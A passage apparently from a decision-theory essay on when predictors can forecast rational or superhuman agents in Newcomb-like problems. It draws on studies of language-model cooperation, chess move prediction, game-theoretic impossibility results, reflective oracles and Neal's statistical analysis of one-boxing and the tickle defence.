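Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching fully to cooperation between 60% and 80%. A predictor that knew where a model switched could have forecast most of its answers. GPT-5.4 mini was even easier to predict, because it defected at every level. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at higher levels.

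Haiku's odd pattern disappeared when Kundu and colleagues named the test behind the similarity score. Whichever test they named, Haiku cooperated more often as the score rose. Some models also cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar. Ten answers are too few to show a firm disposition, since a model that cooperates only 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of cooperating ten times in a row.

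A much larger study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), had 25 models play 38 games in 51,906 trials. The models were similarly good at competitive play, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last, so a predictor that knew only its usual choice would have been wrong about the final round. Cooperating in early rounds can encourage the other player to cooperate later, so the repeated game tests Newcomb-like reasoning less directly than the one-shot version.

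The company that made a model was the best guide to how cooperative it would be, but cooperation could change greatly between generations of a company's models. It fell 33-fold at OpenAI and rose sevenfold at Google. A predictor that had studied only a company's older models would need to test the new one before relying on what it had learned.

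## When rationality makes an agent predictable, and when it does not

A predictor can sometimes forecast what a rational target will do without any record of the target's behaviour. If the predictor knows what the target wants, and one option clearly serves that aim best, it can expect the target to take that option. The predictor doesn't have to reproduce the target's reasoning, as long as it reaches the same answer.

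A rational agent is easiest to predict when it has a dominant option, one that gives it a better result whatever anyone else does. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. An observer who knows only these payoffs can predict that a rational player who treats the other's choice as fixed will defect.

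Another of Fourny's games takes two steps. Ann picks a row and Ben picks a column. Ann's payoff is listed first.

| | Ben chooses Left | Ben chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses Up | 0, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Ann chooses Down | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ben does better with Right whichever row Ann chooses, so he should choose it. Ann has no dominant option, but if she sees that Ben will choose Right, she should choose Up. Up and Right form the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing their choice alone.

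Skill makes Ann easier to predict here, because an observer can work out a capable Ann's choice from the table alone. A careless Ann might go for the 3 in the bottom row, so the observer would also need to know how careless she is.

The same forecast fits every rational player with these payoffs, so it can be accurate without creating any dependence, as with Neal's perfectly rational participants.

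### How well the best move predicts the actual move

Chess is a good test of this method because a best move exists but is often hard to find. A player typically has 20 or more legal moves, so random guessing would match the player's choice at most about 5% of the time.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) measured how often chess programs pick the move a person played. They took games from the website Lichess, where the average rating is 1525, and sorted them into nine groups with ratings from 1100 to 1900. Each group supplied about 500,000 positions. They left out each side's first five moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left.

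The study compared three families of chess programs. Stockfish searches for the best move, and its weaker versions look fewer moves ahead. Leela learned by playing against itself, and its weaker versions come from earlier in its training. Maia has a network based on Leela's, but each version learned from 12 million games between people in one rating group.

| Program | Highest match rate | Rating of the players it matched best |
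|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, looking 1 half-move ahead | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, looking 15 half-moves ahead | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, weakest version compared | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version compared | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Every version of Stockfish matched the moves of stronger players more often than those of weaker ones. For the strongest version, the match rate was five percentage points higher for players rated 1900 than for players rated 1100. This fits the argument from rationality. Leela and Maia also matched players' moves more often when the best move was much better than the second best, as when a player has to recapture a piece.

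In chess, the best move was a poor guide to most individual choices. Maia, a model trained on human games, predicted them better, and its accuracy was 5–10 percentage points lower when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let it search ahead as a chess engine does. Even so, stronger amateurs were slightly easier to predict, because the highest rate at which Maia matched players' moves rose slightly with the rating of the players it had learned from.

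Newer programs have improved on these figures. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that their Maia-3 matches 57.1% of people's moves, against 55.9% for the best earlier program on the same 884,049 positions. The improvement was larger for higher-rated players. A version of Maia-3 about one-sixteenth the size reached 55.4%, so making the predictor bigger doesn't seem to help much. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable for any predictor because some positions have several best moves, as Monroe and colleagues note when discussing engines.

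More skilled agents aren't always more predictable. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) describes models that forecast a move from patterns typical of players at the same level. Their accuracy dipped around the 50th half-move, most of all for novices and experts, whose decisions varied more than those of intermediate players.

Most of these tests use a strong program to predict weaker players, while the dispute is about weaker predictors and stronger agents. But McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also measured how often the programs agreed with one another. The Maia version trained on players rated 1100, well below the site's average, picked the same move as the strongest Leela in 57% of positions. The strongest Stockfish matched Leela's move in only 47%.

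Maia may have done well partly because its network is like Leela's. The positions also came from amateur games, in which the right move may often have been obvious. Still, Maia predicted most of a far stronger engine's moves after learning only from below-average amateurs. Stockfish and Leela both play to win, but they agreed on the next move only 47% of the time, which counts against the idea that very capable agents with the same goal will take the same actions.

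### Players who expect others to foresee their choices

The forecast that a rational player will defect assumes each player treats the other's choice as fixed. Fourny drops this assumption. His players are rational and predict each other correctly, and both would still have been true if one of them had chosen differently. In Newcomb's problem, such a player takes one box, because if she had taken both, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty.

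To find out what these players do, Fourny eliminates outcomes that nobody would knowingly accept. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Defecting guarantees a player at least 1. Anyone who foresaw an outcome that gave her 0 would have defected instead, so the two outcomes with a lone cooperator can't occur.
2. With those outcomes gone, cooperating guarantees 2. Anyone who foresaw mutual defection, which pays 1, would have cooperated instead, so that can't occur either.
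3. Only mutual cooperation is left.

In Ann and Ben's game, the same procedure leaves Up and Right, which is also the Nash equilibrium.

Fourny proves that at most one outcome survives and that, if one does, no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. He tried 12 million games in which two players had three options each, and an outcome survived in about 9 million of them. The method doesn't allow for players who randomize or who are indifferent between two outcomes.

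A predictor that knew the payoffs could run this procedure without being especially clever. It wouldn't have to be perfect, either. As Fourny points out, the players only have to believe that others foresee their choices, so a player who sincerely believes this will cooperate whether or not anyone can predict her.

Knowing that a target is rational helps a predictor less when the target is superhuman, because the target may have good reason to doubt that a much weaker predictor foresees its choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rational target might cooperate or defect depending on whether it believes the predictor foresees its choice, so the predictor cannot forecast that choice from the payoffs alone.

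### When the equilibrium doesn't reveal the move

In matching pennies, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails without seeing the other's coin. One wins a dollar if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. Whichever sides they choose, the loser would have won by switching. The only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

An observer who works this out knows both players' strategies exactly but still guesses only half of their moves correctly. A less skilled player who chooses heads 60% of the time is easier to predict, because the observer can be right 60% of the time by always guessing heads. In this game, skill makes a player harder to predict, at least if the skilled player has a private source of randomness.

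Knowing the probability of each action would still be useful, but Foster and Young prove in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that rational players may never learn even these probabilities.

### Foster and Young's example

Their example is a version of matching pennies with prizes instead of money. Player A wants the coins to match, and player B wants them to differ.

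| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| A plays heads | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| A plays tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

Each player knows how much they like each prize and how much they mind paying for one, but not the other player's tastes. They play once a day, and their tastes never change. Suppose at first that they care only about the current day's result.

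For ten days, B has alternated between tails and heads, ending with heads. A might expect tails on day 11 and, wanting a match, play tails. But if B, who wants a mismatch, is good at predicting A, she foresees this and plays heads, so A's forecast is wrong. Any other pair of definite plans has the same problem, because one player would want to do something the other didn't expect. If both are forecasting well, at least one must be planning to randomize.

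A strictly rational player randomizes only if she expects exactly as much from heads as from tails. Suppose the first ten days lead B to think that A will play heads with probability 0.127. She is indifferent only if

> 0.127 × (buying a cone) + 0.873 × (eating chips) = 0.127 × (drinking a coke) + 0.873 × (buying a shake),

where each item stands for its value to her. To take some invented numbers, let buying either prize be worth −1 to her and eating the chips be worth 1. The left side is then 0.746, and the right side matches it only if she values the coke at 1.619/0.127, or about 12.75. If she likes coke slightly more than that, she plays tails for certain. If she likes it slightly less, she plays heads for certain.

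B's tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the chance that they satisfy the equation exactly is zero. A different history would produce a different equation, but only a finite number of histories are possible by any given day, so the chance that she is ever indifferent is still zero. The same is true of A, so on any given day at least one of them is forecasting badly.

### The general theorem

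The economist James Jordan had already used this argument for short-sighted players. Foster and Young extend it to players who care about the future, under these conditions:

- Two players repeat a game forever, and both see every move.
- Apart from small random amounts, one player's gain is the other's loss. Without those amounts, every equilibrium would give each option some chance of being chosen.
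- Chance fixes the random amounts once, before play begins, by drawing them from a continuous distribution. Both players know the distribution, but each learns only their own payoffs.
- At every stage, each player does what is best for them given their forecasts, counting later payoffs for less than earlier ones.
- The players update their forecasts using only the moves they have seen.

If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs the probability is 1 that at least one player never learns to predict the other. Play also does not come close to an equilibrium. This holds for any learning rule and any initial beliefs.

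Under Foster and Young's fairly lenient definition, a player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts shrinks to zero as the game goes on. The error is the gap between the probability the player forecasts and the probability the opponent actually uses, so the player doesn't have to predict which action a randomizing opponent will end up taking.

Occasional bad forecasts have little effect on a player's long-run average error. Suppose a player's forecasts are perfect except on days 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, when the error is 1, the largest possible. The average squared error after 1,000 days is only 0.004, and it will continue to shrink if later bad days follow the same pattern. By contrast, a player who forecasts a 50% chance of heads every day against an opponent who always plays heads will have an average squared error of 0.25 no matter how long they play.

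The proof is harder for patient players because they can follow complicated plans that don't involve randomizing. Suppose both forecast well for a long time. Either could break roughly even by tossing a fair coin, and one's gains are almost exactly the other's losses, so neither can expect to gain much. If one strongly favoured heads, the other would foresee this and profit. Both must therefore randomize for many days in a row. This again requires them to be exactly indifferent, which has probability zero.

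Using the evidence better wouldn't solve the problem. Foster and Young consider players who correctly infer all they can about their opponent's tastes from the moves so far. These players' forecasts would be right on average over all the opponents who could have made those moves, but would fail to come close for almost every individual opponent.

### What an outside observer can see

The theorem is about two players trying to outguess each other. Foster and Young stress that an outside observer may still find regularities in the players' average behaviour.

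In fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent will keep choosing each action as often as before, and picks the best response. When two players follow this rule in matching pennies, their long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium of half heads and half tails. Each comes to believe that the other is tossing a fair coin, although typically neither is randomizing. An observer who knew the rule, the payoffs and the players' initial beliefs could calculate every move in advance.

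Newcomb's predictor is more like this observer than like either player. It may have read the target's code, while Foster and Young's players learn only from moves. Its target doesn't get many rounds in which to study it. The two sides' interests needn't conflict, since a target that one-boxes gains if the predictor foresees that choice. Where the theorem does apply, it implies only that at least one side predicts badly, and that side could be the target.

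### The grain of truth

In an earlier, more hopeful theorem from 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave conditions under which rational players in a repeated game do learn to predict each other. Each player's initial beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy.

A player can learn an opponent's strategy even after giving it a tiny initial probability, because the evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose a player thinks there is one chance in a million that the opponent always plays heads, and otherwise expects fair coin tosses. Each heads doubles the odds in favour of "always heads". After 20 heads in a row the two possibilities are about equally likely, and after 30 the odds are more than 1,000 to 1. But if the player gives the true strategy an initial probability of zero, no evidence can raise that probability.

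Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that this condition is hard to meet, because players who respond well to what they learn may do things their opponents had ruled out. In his example, two people play repeated matching pennies, and each believes the other will always play heads, always play tails, or toss a fair coin every time. Each could learn to recognise any of these strategies, but none of the three is a best response to these beliefs. An obvious best response is to watch the opponent's first move and then keep playing whatever beats it.

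Suppose both players do this and begin with heads. From then on, the player who wants a match always plays heads, and the other always plays tails. The player who wants a match has seen heads followed by tails, so he concludes that his opponent is tossing a coin. If that were true, heads would be as good as tails, so he has no reason to change. He loses every day but still expects heads half the time. His opponent soon predicts him almost perfectly, and anyone watching would spot the pattern within a week.

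Letting the players consider more strategies doesn't remove the difficulty, because the best responses become more complicated too. Nachbar proves that in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many other games, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every strategy in a given set and also find a best response within it. His proof covers sets that treat the players and their options alike, include trivial variations of each strategy, and contain a non-random counterpart to every randomizing strategy. He concludes only that nobody can rule out a failure to learn, not that failure is certain or even likely.

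### A set of strategies that contains its own best responses

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) describes a large set of strategies that meets Kalai and Lehrer's condition. The construction relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that a program can query about any program, including itself. One query might be whether another program's chance of playing heads is greater than some number p. The oracle answers correctly if the chance is above or below p, but may answer randomly if it is exactly p.

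Random answers let the oracle handle programs designed to do the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to play heads, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program plays heads with probability exactly 1/2, which is the one case in which the oracle may answer at random.

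The oracle also prevents an endless regress. If each player predicts the other by simulation, the first has to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned. Players who share a reflective oracle can ask it for each other's probabilities instead of simulating each other.

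Wyeth and colleagues prove that the set of strategies open to programs with such an oracle includes every strategy an ordinary program could follow. The set also contains best responses to beliefs that cover the whole set, so players can optimize without leaving it. In a repeated game with known payoffs, players with these beliefs eventually come close to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, such players eventually choose heads about half the time if they care little about the future.

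This doesn't contradict the two negative results. Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because the set contains a randomizing strategy with no non-random counterpart. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply because the payoffs can't be arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

Nobody could build a reflective oracle as described. The 2016 paper calls its solution "purely theoretical", though an ordinary program can approximate some reflective oracles more and more closely, even if it can never calculate how close it is. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify assuming that all players share the same oracle. Even with a shared oracle, players of matching pennies would learn only the probabilities of each other's moves and would still guess wrong half the time.

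### When a more capable target is easier to forecast

A simple model shows when a target's capability helps its predictor. Suppose a target has two options, one better than the other by the target's own standards. The predictor picks out the better option correctly with probability s, and forecasts that the target will take whichever option it picked. The target takes the better option with probability r. If their mistakes are independent, the forecast is right with probability sr + (1 − s)(1 − r).

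| Chance that the predictor identifies the better option | Accuracy if the target takes it 80% of the time | Accuracy if the target takes it 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 89% |
| 70% | 62% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 38% | 30% |

A more capable agent is easier to predict if the predictor is more likely than not to see which option is better, and harder to predict if the predictor tends to misjudge the options. In chess, for example, an obvious capture might lose the queen three moves later. A weak predictor misses this and expects the capture, which is wrong for a strong player but may be right for a weak one who makes the same mistake.

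The model doesn't apply to matching pennies, where neither option is better until the other player has chosen. There is no best move for the predictor to find, and a capable player has fewer habits to exploit.

Newcomb's problem fits the model if "better" means what the target's own decision theory recommends. Under EDT, the better option can also depend on how accurate the target thinks the predictor is. This hardly matters with $1,000 in the transparent box, because EDT then recommends one-boxing whenever the target thinks the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

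With $800,000 in the transparent box, the threshold is 90%, so a target that estimates the predictor's accuracy at 91% takes one box and a target that estimates it at 89% takes both. A superhuman target might estimate the accuracy in a way that its predictor couldn't reproduce, which could make its choice unpredictable at these stakes.

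## Statistical prediction, and what the target knows about itself

A predictor that can't follow anyone's reasoning can still forecast choices if different kinds of people tend to choose differently. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, suggests that a philosopher who has put Newcomb's problem to generations of students might become remarkably good at predicting what new students will choose.

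Neal works through an example with two groups. The larger group contains 80% of the population, and 5% of its members one-box. The smaller group contains the other 20%, and 55% of its members one-box. Out of 1,000 people:

| | One-box | Two-box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Smaller group | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The obvious rule is to predict two-boxing for everyone in the larger group and one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group. It correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4%).

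Neal wants the predictor to be equally accurate for both choices, which it can achieve by randomizing. It predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. On average, it then gets another 5.6 one-boxers right and another 105.6 two-boxers wrong, so both accuracies are 77.0%, the highest equal accuracy these groups allow.

One-boxers now average $770,000 and two-boxers $231,000. The dependence is 0.54, far above the 0.001 at which EDT starts to recommend one-boxing. The obvious rule has a dependence of 0.63, so making the accuracies equal reduces the predictor's skill.

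The best forecast for a group can also differ from what most of its members do. In another of Neal's examples, 10% of people belong to a group in which 40% one-box, and nobody outside the group one-boxes. The predictor does best by forecasting one-boxing for 94.1% of the group, although 60% of the group will two-box. It then correctly predicts 94.1% of all one-boxers and 94.1% of all two-boxers.

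### Finding out how each group chooses

Broad groups usually contain many people of both kinds, so a predictor does better with narrow ones. It can define a narrow group by combining attributes, such as being born in North America, having taken a philosophy course, being under 180 cm tall and having a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. An attribute can be useful without influencing the choice. Height probably doesn't influence it, but height correlates with sex, which might.

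Twenty yes-or-no attributes divide people into over a million groups, and counting the choices in each group would take hundreds of millions of people. Neal suggests a statistical model in which the attributes and the choice affect one another only in pairs. The predictor then has to estimate 231 numbers instead of about two million. It can use the model to sort people into a few bands by their estimated chance of one-boxing, then count the actual choices in each band with a fresh sample.

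The counting is difficult because people may not do what they say they would do in a hypothetical case. Neal's predictor therefore falsely tells a sample of people that they face a real Newcomb problem with a predictor of some stated accuracy. It backs this up with false evidence, perhaps by bribing others to pose as earlier participants, and then records what the people in the sample choose.

Hearing the predictor's stated accuracy may affect people's choices, so the figure has to match the accuracy the predictor achieves after they hear it. Suppose the predictor claims to be 70% accurate, but can then predict only 65% of the choices correctly. It has to try again with new people and a lower figure. In principle this could continue down to 50%. Neal thinks that is unlikely, because people who trust the predictor less might two-box more often without becoming any harder to sort into groups.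 Once the predictor finds a figure that matches its results, it can state that figure truthfully.

Two surveys in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* show how much presentation can matter. Both described a machine that had made two million predictions without a mistake. In the first, 84 of 99 people (84.8%) one-boxed, and in the second, 31 of 92 (33.7%) did. The second survey added a sentence saying that the machine gathered its information before the show, asked four comprehension questions instead of two, and recruited people through a different website. The paper's leading explanation is the extra questions, which made people consider what would happen if the machine were wrong, but the surveys can't separate the effects of the three changes. Each survey excluded about 71% of its participants, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. A predictor that applied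 one survey's rates to the other would have badly misjudged how common one-boxing was.

### Shafir and Tversky's experiment

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) gave 40 people a Newcomb problem whose predictor supposedly used statistics. After several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas, the participants read that an MIT program had analysed their answers and predicted their final choice. One box held 20 points, and the other held 250 or nothing. The instructions said that 92% of people who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both.

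On these figures, one-boxers would average 230 points and two-boxers 62.5. Of the 40 participants, 26 one-boxed (65%) and 14 took both.

No such program existed, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. That is a dependence of 0.41. At these stakes, a dependence of only 0.08 is enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing.

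The rule probably wouldn't do as well with new people, because the experimenters chose it using the same 40 participants they tested it on. The participants also read false accuracy figures before choosing, and might have chosen differently if they had seen the rule's true accuracy. Neal adds that only about a dollar was at stake and that the session took around 40 minutes, so few people can have thought hard about the problem. The experiment is weak evidence about what people would do for a million dollars, but it suggests that a crude record of related choices can contain enough information for a Newcomb problem.

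### When the group already reveals the forecast

Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about an oracle named Cassandra, who predicts the choices of contestants on a game show. Cassandra asks one contestant only about her graduate studies in philosophy. The student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal points out that the student, whom the story seems to mock, could have known the box was empty before she chose, because her fellow students overwhelmingly favour two-boxing and Cassandra had no other information about her.

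The student's choice would normally be evidence about the forecast, because it indicates what kind of person she is. But once she knows which group Cassandra put her in and what Cassandra forecasts for that group, this knowledge screens off her choice, meaning that the choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast.

The same thing can happen with the predictor that is right 77.0% of the time. Suppose the target knows the sizes of the two groups, their one-boxing rates and the predictor's rule, and considers itself typical of its group. Its belief about the opaque box should then depend on how sure it is of which group it is in.

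| What the target knows about its group | Chance the box is full if it one-boxes | Chance if it two-boxes | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the groups' sizes | 77.0% | 23.0% | 0.54 |
| 90% sure it is in the larger group | 61.3% | 18.2% | 0.43 |
| 99% sure it is in the larger group | 22.5% | 14.3% | 0.08 |
| 99.99% sure it is in the larger group | 13.99% | 13.90% | 0.0009 |
| Certain it is in the larger group | 13.9% | 13.9% | 0 |
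| Certain it is in the smaller group | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A target that is certain of its group should take both boxes under EDT as well as CDT. But a target in the larger group has to be about 99.99% sure of its group before it should take both boxes under EDT. With $100,000 in the transparent box, being 99% sure would be enough.

These figures are awkward for EDT, which recommends one-boxing to a target that doesn't know its group but would recommend two-boxing whichever group the target learned it was in. An EDT target might even prefer not to find out. If it stays ignorant and one-boxes, it can expect $770,000. If it is going to learn its group, it can expect only about $312,000 before finding out, because it will then two-box regardless and its choice gives no evidence about its group. A defender of EDT can reply that people who one-box in ignorance do end up richer.

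Neal sides with CDT and thinks a target should two-box however much it knows. He suspects that uncertainty itself leads some people to one-box. Shafir and Tversky found that people sometimes cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they don't know the other player's choice, even though they would defect if they knew it, whichever choice it was.

### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells had already used screening off to defend EDT in the smoking lesion, where a hidden condition causes both smoking and cancer. Philosophers call his argument the tickle defence, because a smoker might notice a craving, or "tickle", before deciding. As Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets it out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

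1. The condition can influence the choice only through a person's beliefs and desires.
2. Among people with the same beliefs and desires, those with the condition are therefore no likelier to smoke than those without it.
3. For someone who knows her own beliefs and desires, smoking is then no further evidence that she has the condition.
4. So if she enjoys smoking, EDT recommends it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of people have the condition. Of these, 90% have cravings, compared with 10% of everyone else. People with cravings smoke 80% of the time and people without them 10% of the time. Then 52% of smokers have the condition, but only 8% of non-smokers do. Among people with cravings, 69% have the condition whether they smoke or not.

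Eells thought that similar reasoning would lead an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This is harder to defend, because the targets all want money and believe the same things about the boxes. If some groups one-box more than others, the likely reason is that their members reason differently. Eells replied that a common cause couldn't affect a rational person's decision rule. Neal answers that this requires everyone to have settled which decision theory is right, and that whichever side is wrong, its philosophers have persisted in their mistake for decades.

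Ahmed gives another reason to think the lesion wouldn't work through people's decision rules. The lesion would have to make people smoke even if they had never heard of its link to cancer, and EDT and CDT agree about what those people should do. Neal accepts this for the usual story, but he describes a world in which everyone knows the facts and wants to smoke, so only a difference in reasoning could explain the correlation. In that world, the smoker has no tickle to notice before she decides.

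Ahmed agrees that one should smoke in the usual smoking lesion, but he thinks the tickle defence shows only that someone who can sense the tickle isn't facing a problem that tests EDT against CDT. He also holds that a person in Newcomb's problem has "no evidence that relevantly distinguishes him now from" the others who face it. By that standard, a target that knows its group and the predictor's rule isn't in Newcomb's problem.

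Ahmed suggests that Shafir and Tversky's participants may have believed that the program detected their first inclinations. If they did, and they knew what those inclinations were, EDT would have recommended taking both boxes. Neal agrees with the inference, but sees little reason to think the participants believed this about the program.

*Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) objects that the tickle defence "solves the problem by dismissing it". The objection is fair if the aim is to decide between EDT and CDT. But people who doubt that superhuman agents would face Newcomb-like choices may welcome the dismissal, because if such agents know themselves well enough, the two theories will seldom differ on how they should act when facing a statistical predictor.

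### Whether thinking supplies the missing knowledge

The tickle defence assumes that agents know their own beliefs and desires. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that they can acquire this knowledge by deliberating. In his model, as Khan describes it, the target starts by thinking the box is much more likely to be full if it one-boxes than if it two-boxes. As it deliberates, these two probabilities move closer together. Once they are equal, its choice is no longer evidence of whether the box is full, and EDT recommends two-boxing.

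Khan shows that the same process doesn't always make EDT agree with CDT. In her version of Death in Damascus, Tereza gains 10 if she survives and loses 1 if she flees to Aleppo. She begins 99% sure that Death will be in whichever city she chooses. If her estimates for staying and for fleeing meet halfway, she comes to think Death is equally likely to be in either city. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so she stays. A version of CDT that also models deliberation would have her flee with probability 0.474.

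Huttegger allows for an exception when a target believes that the predictor understands its decision-making better than the target itself does. Factors that the target can't uncover by thinking then influence its choice, so some dependence between the choice and the prediction may remain.

*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* points out that the defence can also fail if an agent doesn't always carry out its choices. Suppose the lesion also made people light cigarettes absent-mindedly after deciding not to. A smoker might then learn nothing new about the lesion from her decision, but she would learn something from finding a lit cigarette in her hand.

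### Knowing the group but not its habits

A target can know which group it is in without knowing how that group chooses. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker recalls that when he first encountered Newcomb's problem, he assumed nearly everyone would take both boxes, and he later admitted he was wrong. If a target doesn't know how its group chooses, its own choice is evidence about what people like it do, and so about what the predictor forecast.

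Neal calculates how strong this evidence is when the predictor is right 70% of the time. The target knows its group and the sizes of both groups, but considers every one-boxing rate equally likely until it takes the predictor's accuracy into account. If the groups are the same size, the target should still expect the forecast to be right 70% of the time. If they contain 80% and 20% of the population, it should expect 71.7% accuracy in the larger group (a dependence of 0.43) and 63.1% in the smaller (0.26). The figure is lower for the smaller group because the predictor can reach 70% overall without predicting that group very well.

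A target's choice is weaker evidence about the prediction when the target already holds firmer opinions about how the groups choose. In one of Neal's cases, a target in the smaller group initially thinks its own group probably one-boxes more than the larger group. It should expect the box to be full 77% of the time if it one-boxes and 71% if it two-boxes. The dependence falls to 0.056, which is still 56 times the minimum for EDT to recommend one-boxing.

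Neal also describes a predictor that makes the same forecast for everyone. The targets know that either 70% or 30% of people one-box, but not which. The predictor knows, and fills every box if one-boxers are in the majority and none if they aren't. A target that considers itself typical and has no idea which figure is right should be 70% sure the box is full if it one-boxes and 30% sure if it two-boxes. So its dependence is 0.4, although every target will find the same thing in the box.

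Something similar could happen with superhuman agents that all reason alike, since a predictor could give the same forecast for all of them. If a target already knows how the others chose, it knows the forecast too, and its choice is no evidence about what is in the box. If it doesn't know how they chose, its own choice is very good evidence of what the others did, and EDT may recommend one-boxing.

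### Whether a more capable target is freed

A target can free itself from this dependence only if it knows what the predictor looked at, how the predictor classified it and what the predictor forecasts for that class. A capable target may be able to work out some of this from very little information. But the predictor can keep its categories secret, or use ones that targets can't easily check, such as brain volume or the presence of certain genes. An AI might be better able than a person to inspect itself, though capability doesn't guarantee this. When Blandfort and Pawar asked language models to forecast their own behaviour, the average behaviour of other models was a much better predictor than the models' own forecasts.

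Hoang gives a formula for how much the target's self-knowledge matters. Let p be the target's own probability that it will one-box. The predictor calculates a probability of its own from more data, and fills the box with that probability. The target doesn't know the predictor's figure, but it has expectations about it, and the variance measures how widely it expects the figure to vary. The dependence is then

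> variance of the predictor's figure / p(1 − p).

If p is 0.5 and the target thinks the predictor's figure is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, the variance is 0.16 and the dependence is 0.64. If the predictor's figure is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4, the dependence falls to 0.04. If the predictor knows nothing that the target doesn't, its figure is certain to be 0.5, and the dependence is zero.

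Self-knowledge alone therefore isn't enough. A target that is 99% sure it will one-box still has a dependence of 1 if it expects the predictor to know its choice for certain. The dependence reflects how much of the target's remaining uncertainty the predictor can resolve. Under EDT, the target can't avoid the problem by becoming completely sure of its choice. EDT evaluates each alternative using the probabilities of outcomes given that act, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) notes that these are undefined for an act the target is certain not to perform.

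Hoang's proof assumes that the predictor has all the target's data and more. That might be true of a company that can read an AI's memory, but not of most people facing a superhuman agent. At the other extreme, a target that has all the predictor's data can calculate the forecast. When each side knows things that the other doesn't, Hoang expects the same pattern but does not prove it.

The target doesn't get richer by escaping the dependence. A target that learns it is in the larger group of Neal's first example still has only a 13.9% chance of finding the million. If everyone in the smaller group learned the rule and followed EDT, they would all take both boxes, and their one-boxing rate would fall from 55% to zero. A predictor that measured that rate again would then stop putting the million in their boxes.

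### Targets without precedent

When an agent is the first of its kind, a statistical predictor has no record of how others of that kind chose in Newcomb's problem. The predictor has to rely on a wider group, such as AI systems in general, and the agent may doubt that what is true of that group is true of itself.

Neal calculates how accurate a target should expect a predictor to be when the predictor ignores a trait the target knows it has. In the example, the predictor sorts people into two groups of equal size and is right 70% of the time. If half of all people have the trait, the target should still expect 70%. If only 20% have it, the target should expect 56.2%, a dependence of 0.12, because the predictor could reach 70% overall while doing little better than chance on this minority. If the target is unique and its tendencies are unrelated to anyone else's, its choice is no evidence of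 how the predictor's groups behave, and the dependence is zero.

That calculation treats the one-boxing rate for each combination of group and trait as unrelated to the others. Neal also tries a more realistic assumption, that the group and the trait each raise or lower the rate separately. He also treats the trait's frequency as uncertain but likely to be under half. A target with the trait should then expect the forecast to be right 68% of the time. An unusual target may still share most of the influences behind its group's choices.

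At the usual stakes, even a small chance of resemblance is enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. Suppose a new kind of agent thinks there is a 5% chance that it is like the people in Neal's first example, and a 95% chance that its choice has no connection with the forecast. If choosing doesn't change those odds, the dependence is 5% of 0.54, or 0.027. EDT would recommend taking both boxes only if the agent put the chance of resemblance below about 0.2%.

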